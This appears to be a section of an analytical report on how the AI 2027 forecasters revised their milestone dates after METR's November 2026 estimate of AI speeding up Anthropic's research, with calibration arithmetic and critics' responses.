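### How the group's medians moved

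*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability as AI improves itself) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

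The authors therefore expected a multiplier below 1. If AC arrives in 2028 instead of January 2027, the multiplier is between 0.47 and 0.64, depending on the month. Lifland's median of 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC) implies a multiplier of about a third. Actual progress ran at 65–75% of the scenario's pace, which is faster than either man's median implied.

The table lists the milestones separately and adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's term for AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The dates in brackets show when the forecaster held each median.

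| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion | 2027 (mid-2024), 2028 (April 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 (December 2025), mid-2028 (April 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | about the end of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | SC | 2030 (April 2025) |
| Lifland | AC | mid-2032 (December 2025), January 2030 (August 2026) |
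| Lifland | SAR | about 2030 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July 2025), 2035 (November 2025) |
| FutureSearch | SC | early 2030s (April 2025) |

Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. Their slower median shows that people who knew the same model and evidence could reach a later date than 2027 or 2028.

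Lifland's median for the same milestone moved about three years earlier in three months. Reading his dates (2030, 2032, 2030, 2027) as one series understates this last change, because the 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a more demanding milestone than AC.

The earlier revisions mostly moved the dates later. Lifland pushed his date for TED-AI back by two years in July 2025, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI could slow developers down. He pushed it back again in November because of early results from a new model that the AI Futures Project published in December. During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

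### What revisions show about a forecaster

A forecaster who expects to give an event a 40% chance next month should give it 40% today. A good forecaster's revisions therefore shouldn't follow a predictable direction. Someone who moves the same way at every update is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. The group pushed its forecast back in 2025 and brought it forward in 2026, which is mildly reassuring on this test and counts against the suspicion that it picks whatever date causes most alarm.

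Moving in both directions does not make a forecaster accurate, because someone who reacts to every piece of noise does so too. Probabilities allow a sharper check than medians. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates correctly until the event is settled, the squared changes along the way add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a forecaster gives AC by the end of 2027 a 30% chance, then revises it to 15%, 25% and 60%. From a 30% start, the squared changes in probability should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. These three revisions already add up to about 0.16, and the last step to 100% or 0% will bring the total to about 0.32 or 0.52. A single forecast can exceed the average by chance, but a forecaster whose totals are too high on most questions is overreacting.

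Median dates are harder to judge because they can move later without any error. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median is always about six and a half years away. Each year that passes without the event moves the median date back a year, even though the forecaster had the probability right all along. A later median is evidence against a forecaster only if it has moved further than the original distribution implied.

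One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading asked how much each new data point changed their estimates, and whether a big change could come with little warning. Nine months later, the whole group changed its estimates in response to a single report.

### The November 2026 test

The August version of the AI Futures Model gave probabilities for how much AI would speed up AI progress in the following months. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. They inferred a speed-up of 1.7x from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. If they are right, Kokotajlo's version loses at least 4.6 bits on the log score, while a model that gave the same outcome a 25% chance would lose 2 bits.

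This was the most severe test of the group's model up to then, because the probability was explicit, the date was less than three months away, and the model's forecast of what happens after coding is automated depends on the quantity being tested. The model also failed in an unexpected direction. AI's contribution to research had lagged behind the scenario in the gradings, but the group now put it five months ahead.

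The scenario has 1.7x arriving about 24 months after publication. It actually arrived after 19 months, five months early, which is 1.26 times the scenario's pace. Rescaling the AC date by this multiplier gives August 2026, but METR found that Anthropic's AI was still working mainly as an assistant that autumn. One item can be far ahead of a scenario without the rest following, so a grader should not rescale the end date from a single item.

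Within five days of METR's report, the group published new dates for SAR, calculated in several ways.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated each research task | late 2027 |
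| Extension of staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The first method starts from many simulated futures and discards those that don't match the new figure. The original model put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up below 4%, so fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would show one that large. In most of the remaining runs, AI also has the research taste of a median human researcher or better by September 2026, which is one reason they reach SAR so soon. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, its few extreme runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly.

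The group also tried keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, which is an estimate, as well as 1.7x in November. This gave later dates. In these runs, AI's contribution grows from 0.2 to 0.7 between those months, doubling about every three months. It usually grows faster in runs selected on the November figure alone.

All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They warn that the post may contain modelling errors but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also investigated why the August model had failed but reached no firm answer. The same fault may affect the filtered model, so the new dates are less secure than they look.

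### Replies to the revision

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. In TheZvi, he mainly criticizes the forecasters for not revising months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration themselves. He points out that an Anthropic system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

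If he is right, the group had discounted the companies' statements too heavily and then corrected all at once. But it was reasonable to wait for someone without shares in Anthropic to look at the data. Company staff had also said that AI made them several times as productive, and those reports turned out to be a poor guide to the speed of overall progress.

Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths within six months. The magazine calls that timescale an outlier and says most people worried about extreme risks expect them to be a few years away.

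Naam tested the *AI 2027* scenario against data from inside AI companies. He estimates that its original curve overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap is growing. He grants that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. He also attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to catching up with the companies at the frontier.

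OpenAI's report of 18 November provides the best comparison so far. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on an index similar to the one METR used. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024, a ratio of 1.17. Even if AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.14.

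OpenAI's researchers did use agents heavily, which is the proposed cause of faster progress. Agents' daily working time per researcher rose 11-fold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. If heavy use of agents is enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should show more than a small increase. However, work that agents did in the autumn may only show up in models released months later, and an average since August 2025 would hide an acceleration that began recently. OpenAI's next few models should show whether either explanation is right.

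A survey question in the same report could help test forecasts of AC. OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to the number of people, a team that is indifferent between losing 40% of its people and losing its agents has an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7x. At an uplift of 20x, the answer would be 95%. A company that met the group's rough definition of AC would give up all its engineers to keep its agents. The answers are opinions about research teams and not only about coding, but asking the question every quarter would show whether the company is approaching AC as fast as a forecast requires.

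### Why one surprising figure can mislead

The speed-up of 1.7x was calculated from METR's estimates of Anthropic's overall acceleration (1.9x) and AI's share of it (80%), not measured directly. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate of overall acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

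With 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32x. That is about the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so it would hardly have been a surprise.

The 80% figure is even less certain than the 1.9 figure. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. Outsiders can follow that argument but cannot check most of the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who has seen the evidence, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat).

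A surprising figure should change a forecast less when such figures often turn out to be wrong. Suppose the prior probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x is the model's 4%, and METR would report something like its actual findings 70% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The probability then rises to 0.028/(0.028 + 0.096), or 23%. The report is strong evidence, but a smaller speed-up is still more likely. With a prior of 30%, the probability would rise to 75%.

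The percentages for METR are invented, but they show that to accept 1.7x as roughly correct, the forecasters must conclude that the August model's 4% was much too low, not just that an unlikely event occurred. This may well be true. They had never trusted the model completely, METR had seen far more than any outsider, and they say other evidence also influenced them. But a forecaster who gave the August model a lot of weight, and doesn't know what was wrong with it, should revise their forecast less than someone who never believed it.

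Forecasters who track many quantities should also expect an occasional surprise. If ten independent predictions each have a 4% chance of being badly wrong in one direction, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%. The speed-up mattered more to the group than most of its other quantities, so the group can't dismiss the surprise as chance. But it still has reason to check how its other predictions did before replacing the whole forecast.

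Relying on one source can badly distort a forecast. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines was close on spending and the price of computing power but badly wrong on algorithms. They improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had estimated. Over five years, that rate produces a 243-fold gain instead of an about fourfold one. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about progress on an image-recognition task.
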